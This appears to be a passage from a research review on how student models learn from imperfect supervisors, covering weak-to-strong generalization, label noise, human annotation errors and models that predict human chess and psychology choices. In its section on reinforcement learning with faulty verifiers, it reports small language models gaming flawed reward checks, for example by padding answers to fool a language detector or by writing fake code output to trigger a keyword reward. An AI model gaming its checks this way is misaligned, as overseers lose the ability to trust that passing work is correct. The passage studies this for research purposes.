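In the main part of the same paper, however, Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors on the language benchmarks, on chess puzzles and in reward modeling. This happened even though a larger student has more capacity to fit its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. On the language benchmarks, the trend was especially strong on questions the supervisor got wrong. It also appeared in cross-entropy loss, which reflects how much probability the student gives to the supervisor's answer. They had not stopped training early in these runs, so early stopping cannot explain the trend.

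Students that agreed less with their supervisor did not always recover a larger share of the accuracy gap (PGR). On chess puzzles, larger students agreed less with a given supervisor, but their PGR was also lower. A larger student has a higher ceiling, so it must gain more accuracy to reach the same PGR.

Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when there are few training examples. They point to similar findings in *knowledge distillation*, where researchers train one network to match another's outputs. The trained network often fails to match them, even when it has more than enough capacity.

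They also doubt that the trend will hold for human supervisors, because future models will probably be able to imitate people more easily than the students in these experiments could imitate small models (imitation saliency). A larger student might then copy more of its supervisor's errors, because it understands the supervisor better.

The probe and prompt experiments support this doubt. In both, the student had an easy way to reproduce the supervisor's labels, and it made little use of its advantage over the supervisor. The trend towards less copying in larger students was found with supervisors whose errors were hard to reproduce, so it is weak evidence about supervisors whose errors are easy to reproduce.

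### Similarity between supervisor and student

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether the similarity between a student model's mistakes and its supervisor model's mistakes predicts how much the student will gain from the supervisor. Developers would like to know the gain before training.

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to correct for accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, for a total of 68%. If the actual total is 84%, the similarity is

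(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as we would expect if their errors were unrelated, and a score of 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues extended this measure so that it uses the probabilities models assign to each answer and works on tasks with more than two options.

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes had been less similar to the supervisor's before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. But much of this correlation reflected the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. When they controlled for that difference, the correlation was −0.35, which corresponds to about 12%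 of the remaining variation in gains.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

These averages give a PGR of about 0.46. When the supervisor was wrong but the student trained on correct labels was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. The tasks have two possible answers, so it repeated the supervisor's error the other 28.1% of the time. When the supervisor was right but the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time, so it also learned some things that training on correct labels had not brought out.

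Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation and did not establish a cause. Establishing one would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which remains an open problem. They also trained the students with a loss term that rewards confidence, so their results provide little evidence about plain fine-tuning.

Similarity does not measure how predictable a supervisor's errors are. If the student's own errors are unrelated to question length, a supervisor who errs at random and one who errs on every long question could both have a similarity of 0 to the student. The results of Burns and colleagues suggest that the student would quickly learn the errors on long questions and would hardly learn the random errors at all. Similarity before training shows how much the two models' knowledge overlaps, so a developer would still have to find out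 how easily the student can learn errors it does not already make.

### Wrong labels that fall on a plausible alternative

In a task with many possible answers, a supervisor's errors can be spread over all the wrong answers or concentrated on one. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared these two patterns using a language model of about 395 million parameters that sorts messages, such as support tickets, by choosing from a list of options. Another language model wrote and labeled the 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages.

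In one condition, Khan and Misri replaced about 20% of the training labels with a wrong option chosen at random. In the other, they replaced the same number with the option that models trained on clean labels were most likely to confuse with the correct one. For example, a message about logging in would get the label for password problems. The test labels stayed clean.

| Training labels | Accuracy on test messages |
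|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% |
| 10% random errors | 86.7% |
| 20% random errors | 83.5% |
| 40% random errors | 78.1% |
| 20% errors on the confusable option | 79.4% |

Errors that fell on the confusable option lowered the student's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate and nearly as much as random errors at twice the rate. Each 20% condition changed 548 labels, leaving about 80.6% correct. If we treat the labels as coming from a supervisor with that accuracy, PGR is about 0.46 with random errors and about −0.2 with confusable ones.

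The correct label was still about four times as common as the wrong one for each kind of message, so with enough labels, a student that pools them should have learned the correct answers in both conditions. Here it had only about 78 training messages per answer option, on average, and the confusable errors did more damage. They also did more damage to a much simpler classifier based on word counts, which lost 6.9 points with 20% random errors and 10.1 points with 20% confusable errors. With 40% errors, it lost 19.5 points when they were random and 35.1 points when they were confusable.

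Khan and Misri trained the language model only once in each noisy condition. They also used the test messages to help choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference. None of their runs separated the effect of concentrating the errors on one option from the effect of choosing a plausible option.

To check where an actual labeler's disagreements fall, they had a language model from a different family label the test messages. It disagreed with the answer key on 33 of the questions that had a list of options. It chose the confusable option in 16 of these cases, compared with about nine expected from random choice among the wrong options. The sample is small, and the answer key may be wrong in some cases, but the result suggests that a model's labeling errors lie somewhere between the two artificial conditions.

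### Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

In the experiments above, the student learned from a fixed set of labels. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for each one that a *verifier* accepts. A verifier might be another language model or a program that runs tests on code. It can accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a right one (a *false negative*).

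*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a verifier's errors random if they depend only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if they depend on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Random errors multiply the signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates, so a verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones gives 60% of the signal a perfect verifier would. The student can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not to trigger random ones.

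Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums of several decimal numbers. They trained two small language models, one Qwen and one OLMo, which began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. Then they built errors into the verifier by hand.

Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. Systematic false negatives had much the same effect. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to add repetitive words that fooled the language detector.

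Systematic false positives did lasting damage. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. By about step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly all of the models' wrong answers, so the models had little left to learn from and their accuracy stopped rising. Another verifier accepted anything that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models stopped improving too early but still reasoned mostly correctly. When it was "python", they learned to write code-like text with an invented output, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero, far below its starting level.

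Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by comparing answers that contained a trigger with the models' other answers to the same problems. If answers with the trigger were better than average, rewarding the trigger left most of the useful behavior in place. If they were worse than average and the trigger was common at the start of training, rewarding it taught the models to do the task badly. Triggers that were both rare and associated with worse answers tended to disappear during training.

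The experiment closest to a test at a fixed error rate used the verifier that accepts approximate answers. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, so that it accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This verifier made strictly fewer errors on any given set of answers, but it led to worse results, especially for the OLMo model. With errors accepted on both sides of the correct answer, the models' answers had stayed close to it, but accepting errors on only one side pushed them away.

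A reinforcement learning experiment cannot really fix a verifier's error rate, because the student changes which answers the verifier sees. In the approximate-answer condition, the verifier came to accept nearly 100% of wrong answers, although its rule never changed. An error rate measured before training can therefore be a poor guide to the error rate during training. A student that copies every error in ordinary supervised learning ends up as accurate as its supervisor, but a student in reinforcement learning can do much worse by learning to give wrong answers that its supervisor accepts.

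These patterns were artificial, and the experiments covered a single arithmetic task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines errors that real verifiers make. Before training begins, it measures where a deployed set of checks accepts wrong answers for each task.

### What happens with human supervisors

The supervisors in these experiments were small models, hand-written rules, random number generators or language models, not human labelers. The experimenters chose most of the error patterns because they were easy to produce and control. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to choose errors from which a student generalizes well, such as random label flips, but that these are very unlike the errors human supervisors would make.

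People also combine several kinds of error. A rater may hold a false belief about one topic, get tired towards the end of the day, and prefer long answers whatever the topic. Burns and colleagues twice mixed random and predictable errors by adding noise to a supervisor's labels, but the predictable errors came from a probe in one case and a weak model in the other. The longest-prompt pattern put a wrong label on every question above a certain length, but a human preference for length would probably change the label only in some close cases, so the correct label might still be the most common one among long questions.

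The questions that people label can also be biased. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that research in this area generally assumes the student's data is clean, but in practice both the supervisor and the unlabeled examples are often systematically biased, for example because some groups of people are underrepresented. A student trained on such a dataset may never see a counterexample to a misleading pattern.

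Burns and colleagues proposed having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models, to check directly whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors. Adults who know the right answers could score both the children and the models. A model that has read a great deal of human writing might predict the children's errors more easily than a small language model's, because the children's errors are human.

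## How patterned human labeling errors are in annotation data

Researchers can look for patterns in people's errors by asking them to label items that already have correct labels, then checking whether the errors are concentrated on particular items, such as photographs of trucks taken from the front.

### Relabeling 50,000 photographs

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 tiny color photographs in ten classes, such as cat, truck and ship. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid 747 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel its 50,000 training images. Three workers labeled each image. They earned three cents for each set of ten images and had two minutes to finish it. Wei and colleagues rejected only answers in obvious patterns, such as the same class every time, and never checked answers against the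 correct labels, so careless workers' labels stayed in the data. They call the result CIFAR-10N. For CIFAR-100N, they had one worker label each training image of CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes, by choosing one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it.

A single worker's label in CIFAR-10N was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority label of three workers was wrong 9% of the time. In CIFAR-100N, 40.2% of the labels were wrong, and 25.6% were in the wrong broad group. Working conditions probably explain part of these error rates. Only about 5% of labels were wrong in CIFAR-10H, an earlier relabeling of CIFAR-10's test images in which workers had no time limit and the researchers removed people who did badly on easy images.

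When workers mislabeled an image, they usually chose a similar class. They confused trucks with automobiles, and they swapped about 20% of the snakes and worms in CIFAR-100N. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong, so a student that pooled the labels of each class would learn the error.

In CIFAR-10N, all three workers agreed on 60.27% of images and were all correct on 59.79%, so they agreed on a wrong label for the remaining 0.48%, or about 240 images. If each worker had mislabeled random images and picked a random wrong class, they would have agreed on a wrong label for about three images. But a general tendency to call trucks automobiles could also produce such agreement, even if every truck were equally likely to be mislabeled.

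### Testing whether errors depend on the image

Suppose workers call one deer in ten a horse. If all deer are equally easy to mistake, any large group of deer photographs will contain about one error in ten. If the workers mainly mistake deer without antlers, some groups of similar photographs will contain many more errors than others. Wei and colleagues turned this into a test:

1. They trained an image network on correct labels and used its internal features to sort the photographs of each class into five groups of similar images.
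2. In each group, they counted how often workers had given each label.
3. They made artificial labels with the same rates of confusion between classes as the workers' labels, but spread the errors at random within each class, and counted again.
4. They measured how far the workers' counts differed from the artificial ones, and compared this with the difference between two artificial counts after slight changes to the images.

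For CIFAR-10N as a whole, the workers' errors differed from the artificial ones with a p-value of about 10^−36. Tested one at a time, nine of the ten classes, all but automobiles, differed at the 5% level. CIFAR-100N as a whole also differed clearly, but only about 50 of its 100 classes did individually. Wei and colleagues conclude that errors in the other classes can be treated as depending only on the class.

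That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. A group in CIFAR-100N has about 100 images with one label each, compared with about 1,000 images in CIFAR-10N, so the test could easily miss a moderate pattern. Chance would produce about five significant classes out of 100, so most of the 50 found probably reflect real patterns. The tiny p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison ten times with the same photographs and labels.

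A p-value also does not measure how strongly errors depend on the image. Islam and colleagues use a measure that is 0 when all images in a class have the same chances of each wrong label and grows as those chances vary. They applied it to labels they had produced by artificially corrupting images. These labels resembled people's labels in CIFAR-10H more closely than labels from an earlier artificial method did.

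To measure the practical effect, Wei and colleagues trained the same network, without pretraining, on the workers' labels and on the artificial ones. With correct labels, its accuracy was 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with workers' errors | Accuracy with artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
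| CIFAR-10N, one worker (average) | 17.7% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

On CIFAR-10, people's errors hurt the network much more than artificial errors with the same class confusions. Labels chosen by majority vote, 9% of them wrong, were worse for the network than artificial labels with twice as many errors. Wei and colleagues found that the network memorized people's wrong labels more easily. They attribute this to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images. On CIFAR-100, the difference between the effects of human and artificial errors was about as large as the variation between training runs. Some training methods designed for noisy labels nearly eliminated the difference on both datasets.

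### Errors taken from real disagreements

Relabeling a whole dataset is expensive, but many datasets already contain the labels of people who disagreed with the final answer. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, used such labels to corrupt a dataset. Their main example was TweetNLP, a collection of 1,827 tweets in which 17 experts had marked the part of speech of every word. Crowd workers had later marked the same words. Chong and colleagues replaced expert labels in three ways:

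- With *dissenting labels*, they picked words at random and used a label that someone had given instead of the expert one.
- With *dissenting workers*, they picked a worker at random, used all of that worker's labels that differed from the experts', and continued with another worker until they reached the error rate they wanted.
- With the *crowd majority*, they used the crowd's most common label wherever it differed from the experts' label, which was the case for 20.5% of words.

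They then fine-tuned a pretrained language model at error rates from 0 to 20%. The model's accuracy against the expert labels stayed high throughout when the errors were uniformly random or depended only on the word's true class. It fell in roughly a straight line as the error rate rose when the errors were the more realistic human ones. But its accuracy against test labels with the same kind of errors seemed to improve, so a developer without expert labels would have thought training was going well.

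| Errors in the training and test labels | Accuracy against the corrupted test labels | Accuracy against expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, mostly from dissenting workers | 89.3% | 92.8% |
| 20.5%, from the crowd majority | 89.3% | 82.0% |

In the first row, the model scored lower on the corrupted test labels because it had not learned most of the individual workers' errors. In the second, it scored higher on those labels because it had learned many of the errors the crowd shared.

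Chong and colleagues also measured how much the wrong labels stood out. A trained model has a high loss on a label to which it assigns low probability, so they calculated the distance between the losses on wrong labels and those on correct labels. In TweetNLP, the distance was 5.62 for uniform errors, 5.23 for class-dependent errors, and between 2.33 and 4.02 for the three kinds of human error, with the lowest value for the crowd majority's errors. In a set of movie reviews, it was 2.67 for errors that crowd workers had confirmed. Automatic detectors, which flag improbable labels, had picked which labels the workers checked, so a typical real error may stand out even less.

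### Raters who apply a different rule

Careful raters can also produce systematic errors by following a different rule from the one the developer had in mind. When people describe a photograph, they mention what seems worth saying. They may call a scooter yellow, but they seldom call bananas yellow, because bananas usually are. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, compared people's captions with a separate list of the objects in each photograph. The captions left out one kind of object about half the times it appeared, and left out other kinds less often. A developer who uses captions as a record of what is in a picture therefore has many wrong labels, even though the people who wrote the captions made no mistake.

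Misra and colleagues trained one network to predict caption words directly and another to estimate separately whether something was in the picture and whether people would mention it. The second predicted the captions better, with a mean average precision of 36.3 compared with 34.0, and giving the first as many parameters as the second did not improve its predictions. People's omissions are therefore partly predictable from the picture. Misra and colleagues also point out that a network trained directly on such labels imitates these omissions.

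In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied how people judge whether a summary is faithful to its source, a task closer to rating an AI system's answers. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. But Zhang and colleagues suspected that people approve a summary when most of its sentences are supported. Most datasets of these judgments contain only one verdict per summary.

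Five language models judged every sentence in four collections of summaries. Each summary then received two overall scores. One was its lowest sentence score, which follows the strict rule, and the other was the average. In two collections, the average correlated better with people's verdicts for all five models. In the largest, with 20,000 summaries, the most accurate model's correlations were 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest score. In the other two collections, the average did better for three of the five models.

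A false alarm on a single sentence changes the lowest score completely but the average only slightly, so an unreliable model could favor the average even if people applied the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many errors a model could make before this became a problem, and in a manual check of 492 sentences, all five models were below that limit. They also looked at summaries that people had approved but in which all five models had each flagged a sentence as unsupported. An annotator examined 78 flagged sentences and found that 61 were unsupported.

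We cannot tell from the correlations how many verdicts follow the averaging rule. In a simulation of one collection, the average score's correlation with verdicts was only 0.03 higher than the lowest score's, even when 60% of verdicts followed the rule. Inattention could also make verdicts track the average. If a rater overlooks each unsupported sentence with some probability, summaries with more of them will be rejected more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tired or overloaded raters fall back on an overall impression. Whether raters average or overlook sentences, they are most likely to wrongly approve a summary when only one sentence is wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that models trained on such verdicts may inherit the bias.

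### Errors and legitimate disagreement

A label that differs from the reference is not always an error. Some CIFAR-100 photographs show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers usually chose "man", which Wei and colleagues counted as a mistake when calculating error rates.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes errors, where the reason for a label is invalid, from *human label variation*, where people choose different labels for valid reasons. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They explained every label, and later judged whether each label and its explanation made sense, including their own.

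Chew and colleagues used these data to estimate the components of labeling error in their formula under two definitions of error. The first counts a label as wrong if it differs from the annotators' consensus, and the second if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. The table shows the standard deviation of the log-odds of an error.

| Source of variation | Error as departure from consensus | Error as later rejected by the annotator |
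|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Annotator | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Round of labeling | 0.22 | not estimated |

When errors are defined as departures from consensus, the question being labeled matters most. Questions that Chew and colleagues classed as ambiguous had about nine times the odds of such an error, though this is partly circular because they identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves. When errors are defined as labels that annotators reject as their own mistakes, the annotator matters most. A typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels, and one who was a standard deviation more error-prone rejected about 21%. Annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on the ambiguous questions. Sentence length and shared words barely predicted errors. Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in this task comes mostly from stable differences between people,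 although four annotators are too few to show how much people in general differ.

Neither definition counts a shared misconception as an error. If three of four annotators hold the same false belief, the consensus is wrong and the fourth annotator's correct label counts as an error. If errors are labels that annotators later reject, the misinformed supervisor from the first section makes none, because she never changes her answers.

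Having more people check the reference labels does not necessarily fix them. Chong and colleagues repeated an earlier check of suspicious labels in movie and product reviews, in which workers had spent an average of at most five seconds per review. When they screened workers and tested them during the task, agreement between workers rose from 0.13 to 0.46 for movies and from 0.01 to 0.56 for products, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On 100 reviews that experts also judged, the original check matched the experts' verdict 52 times and the new one 72 times. The experts agreed with each other only 79% of the time. Careless reference labels make people's errors look more random than they are. A consistent but arbitrary labeling convention, such as "flatfish", can also mislead, because it makes correct answers look like systematic errors.

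### How much of the error is systematic

Each dataset allows a rough estimate of how patterned the errors are, but the estimates measure different things.

| Task and source of labels | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 classes, single workers | 74% of the student's lost accuracy came from errors that depended on the particular image |
| Photographs in 100 classes, single workers | 6% of the lost accuracy did |
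| Parts of speech, mostly individual dissenters | The student repeated at most 15% of the errors |
| Parts of speech, crowd majority | The student repeated about 48–68% of the errors |
| Sentence inference, four annotators | Question, annotator and round accounted for 17% of the variation in departures from consensus |

For photographs in ten classes, training on single workers' labels lowered the network's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, and training on artificial labels with the same class confusions lowered it by 1.9. The other 5.4 points (the figures are rounded) come from which images people got wrong. That figure understates the effect of patterned errors, because a tendency to call trucks automobiles is also systematic but appears in both sets of labels. The 6% figure for CIFAR-100, where the most common label for some classes was wrong, is an understatement for the same reason.

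For parts of speech, the student agreed with the crowd on 89.3% of test words. If the crowd was right on 79.5% of them, its accuracy on the whole dataset, then the student made the same errors as the crowd on at least 9.8% of the words, which is 48% of the crowd's errors. Because the student's accuracy was 82.0%, it shared at most 68% of them. The same calculation gives the 15% limit for the dissenters' errors. The dissenters' labels also contained only a quarter as many errors, so the difference is not due to sharing alone.

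The 17% for sentence inference comes from a logistic model that treats each label as the result of an underlying tendency to err. The model fixes the residual variance of that tendency at π²/3, or about 3.29. The question adds 0.55, the annotator 0.09 and the round 0.05. But the remaining 83% is not all independent error, because it includes errors from any false belief that one annotator holds about one topic, which neither the question nor the annotator alone would reveal.

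There is no comparable figure for summaries, since the correlations do not show how many raters average. Most people can also judge the material in all these tasks for themselves. When raters check an AI system's answers on subjects they know little about, a larger share of their errors may be systematic. Even when errors depend on content, people may not be able to predict a particular mistake, which is a harder test of how much a student could learn.

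## How well models predict the mistakes people make

To copy a supervisor's mistake on a question it has never seen, a student has to predict the mistake. Suppose a quiz asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Someone who knows the people taking the quiz might try to predict:

- that a particular person will get the question wrong,
- which wrong answer that person will choose, or
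- the person's answer, whether right or wrong.

Training on labels rewards a student for predicting the person's answer, whether or not the student knows which answers are mistakes. When a question has only two options, as in the longest-prompt experiment by Burns and colleagues, a student that knows the person will err can copy the error by working out the correct answer and reversing it. On the quiz question, knowing that the person will err rules out Canberra but leaves three cities, so the student must also predict which one the person will choose.

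A student that pools labels gives the most common one, so it can predict people's answers perfectly without always copying their mistakes. If 55% of people name Canberra as Australia's capital and 40% name Sydney, it answers Canberra, even if it predicts Sydney's share exactly. Ratings work a little differently, because a rater either accepts an answer or does not. A model that cannot find the correct answer can still gain from predicting which wrong answers raters sometimes accept.

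Overall accuracy at predicting people's answers can also mislead. If people answer 90% of questions correctly, a model that always gives the correct answer predicts 90% of their answers and none of their errors.

### When chess players blunder

Researchers have measured human error most thoroughly in chess. Online sites have recorded hundreds of millions of games between players of known strength, and computers play well enough to identify the players' mistakes.

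Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess positions with at most six pieces. A *tablebase* lists the outcome of every such position if both sides play perfectly. A move is a blunder if it worsens that outcome for the player, for example by turning a certain win into a draw. They collected 24.6 million decisions from amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and 880,000 from international tournaments.

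They then tested which information best predicts a blunder. Their main measure of difficulty was the share of legal moves that are blunders. The dataset contained 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Share of legal moves that are blunders | 73% |
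| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

Ratings and time did not improve the predictions once the difficulty was known, even though a player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200. For tournament players, difficulty alone again gave all of the accuracy, which was 77%. Skill did help when everyone faced the same position. In 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each, a player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy.

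Chess players were worse than the statistical model at identifying positions in which a player had blundered. In an online quiz, 720 people looked at pairs of positions and picked the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, while the model was right on 79% of pairs.

A simple formula fits the blunder rates fairly well. If β is the share of legal moves that are blunders, then

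chance of a blunder = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The formula describes a player who is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The best fit for c is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. In a position with 20 legal moves, 15 of them blunders, the formula predicts that an amateur will blunder about 17% of the time and a tournament player about 3%.

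Difficulty therefore predicts how likely a blunder is, but not which blunder it will be. In this example, an amateur has about a 17% chance of playing each of the five sound moves and about a 1% chance of playing each of the 15 blunders. A student that always played the most likely move would never blunder here, even though it had learned from players who often did.

The formula describes an average, and some positions do not follow it. Anderson and colleagues found several common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In their examples, the player could force a win and had nothing to gain by giving it up. They offer no explanation. Players may pick up a rule of thumb with experience that fails in these positions, which would be similar to a misconception that many students share.

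McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, extended the question to whole games from the website Lichess. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, according to the chess engine Stockfish. Their best neural network was trained on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. On 18 million new moves, half of them blunders, it correctly predicted whether the player would blunder 67.7% of the time given only the board, and 71.7% given also the players' ratings, the clock and Stockfish's evaluation of the position. Random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 56.4% and 63.0% respectively.

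The network did better at predicting groups. For positions that many players had reached, it predicted whether more than 10% of them had blundered. It was right 76.9% of the time on about 119,000 positions, half of which had blunder rates above 10%. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that grouping decisions removes noise.

An accuracy of around 75% can be close to the best possible. Suppose that players blunder 20% of the time in hard positions and 2% of the time in easy ones, and that half of all positions are hard. A forecaster who knows these rates exactly, and is tested on equal numbers of blunders and other moves, does best by predicting a blunder in every hard position and in no easy one. This catches 91% of the blunders and correctly classifies 55% of the other moves, for an accuracy of 73%. But four players in five choose a sound move in the hard positions. If most of them choose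 the same one, a student that gives the most likely move copies none of the blunders made there.

### Which move a player will choose

In the same paper, McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a network called Maia to predict the move itself. Maia has nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players in a different 100-point rating range, together covering ratings from 1100 to 1999. They tested each version on about 500,000 positions from each range. They left out the first ten moves of each game (five by each side), which players have often memorized, and any moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

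They compared Maia with two engines that try to play the best move. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, and Leela learned by playing against itself. Two later networks built on Maia. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced Maia's nine versions with a single network that takes both players' ratings into account, and trained it on 169 million games. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) added the last 20 moves and the state of the clock, and trained a smaller network on 117 million games.

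| Predictor | Best result for any rating range (2020) | Average over three rating groups (2024) | Average over 11 rating groups (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, best version | 41.1% | 40.4% | not tested |
| Leela, best version | 46.0% | 44.5% | not tested |
| Maia, best version | 52.9% | 51.4% | not tested |
| Maia-2 | | 53.3% | not tested |
| Otter | | | 55.2% |

The columns come from different sets of games, so the difference between Maia-2 and Otter is approximate. Kumar S took the Maia-2 figure from the Maia-2 paper instead of running the model on the new games.

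Stockfish predicts about 40% of people's moves without any information about people, because good players and good engines often choose the same move. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues weakened Stockfish by limiting how far it could look ahead, the strongest version they tested was still the best predictor, even of weak players' moves. A weakened engine makes mistakes, but mostly not the ones people make. This is another reason to be cautious about experiments in which a small language model stands in for a human supervisor.

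Maia's errors resemble those of the people it learned from. Each version best predicted the moves of players whose ratings were near those in its training data, usually one range higher. Letting the network search ahead before choosing a move, which is essential to the strength of engines like Leela, made its predictions five to ten percentage points less accurate.

### Why bad moves are harder to predict

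McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that all the move-prediction models did worse on bad moves than on good ones. Accuracy generally rose with the quality of the player's move. It also rose with the gap between the best move and the second best, because when a position has only one good move, that move is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece. Maia was still almost always better than Leela at predicting large mistakes.

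Tang and colleagues found the same decline in Maia-2. They attribute it to people trying to avoid mistakes, which makes good moves more certain and leaves bad ones more random. Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders and tends to predict a sensible move even when the player made a serious mistake. He attributes this to the training objective, which gives little weight to rare events.

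Even a perfect model would match blunders less often than sound moves. Suppose that players in some position choose a sound move 60% of the time, one particular blunder 30% of the time and other blunders 10% of the time. A model that estimates these probabilities exactly and names the most likely move will always name the sound move, so it will be right on 60% of all moves and on none of the blunders. Accuracy on the single most likely move therefore understates how well a model estimates the probability of mistakes.

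Tang and colleagues compared the probabilities that Maia-2 and the strongest version of Maia gave to the moves people actually made. Maia-2 usually gave those moves a higher probability, and its advantage was larger for blunders and smaller errors than for the best moves. However, a model can be good at predicting moves without being good at predicting when a player will go wrong. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tried using their move-prediction models to predict blunders, but networks trained specifically for that task did far better.

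Human chess models underpredict blunders, which Kumar S describes as a limitation. The same tendency is an advantage for a student learning from an imperfect supervisor, because the student doesn't copy the supervisor's rarer mistakes.

### The ceiling set by people's inconsistency

No model can predict every move because, as Tang and colleagues point out, even the same player will not always make the same decision in the same position. If players in a position choose one move 50% of the time, another 30% and a third 20%, a model given only the position can be right at most half the time. Over many positions, the highest possible accuracy is the average frequency of each position's most popular move.

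Without an estimate of that average, we cannot tell how close 55% is to the ceiling. Most of the uncertainty seems to be about which of a few reasonable moves the player will choose. The player's move was among Otter's five most likely moves 91% of the time. Maia-2's average *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, was 4.07, about the same as for a choice among four equally likely moves.

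The highest accuracy a forecaster can reach also depends on the information it has. A version of Otter given only the board and the players' ratings was right 47.6% of the time. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding the clock raised it to 55.2%. Earlier moves may show what kind of game a player likes, and players play differently when they are short of time.

Move history may have helped Otter partly by making up for a weaker network. Maia-2, which is given only the current position and the ratings, was right 53.3% of the time, slightly more often than Otter was when given the move history but not the clock. This weakens Kumar S's conclusion that ignoring earlier moves is the main limitation of models that use only the current position. In the original Maia, adding the previous 12 moves raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

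### Choices in 160 psychology experiments

Chess covers only one kind of thinking. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) assembled a much broader dataset, Psych-101, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They transcribed each experiment into text and trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict what participants did. They named the trained model Centaur.

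Each model's score is based on the probability it gave to the choices people actually made. The original scores are average negative logarithms of these probabilities. Converting them back gives the geometric mean, the typical probability the model gave to a person's choice.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Specialized cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
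| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | none available |

The first row covers the 10% of participants in each experiment whom Binz and colleagues kept out of training. Centaur outperformed the specialized model on 30 of the 32 tasks that had one. The other rows come from experiments that were not in the training data. In one, participants travel by magic carpet, while the versions of the task in Psych-101 used spaceships.

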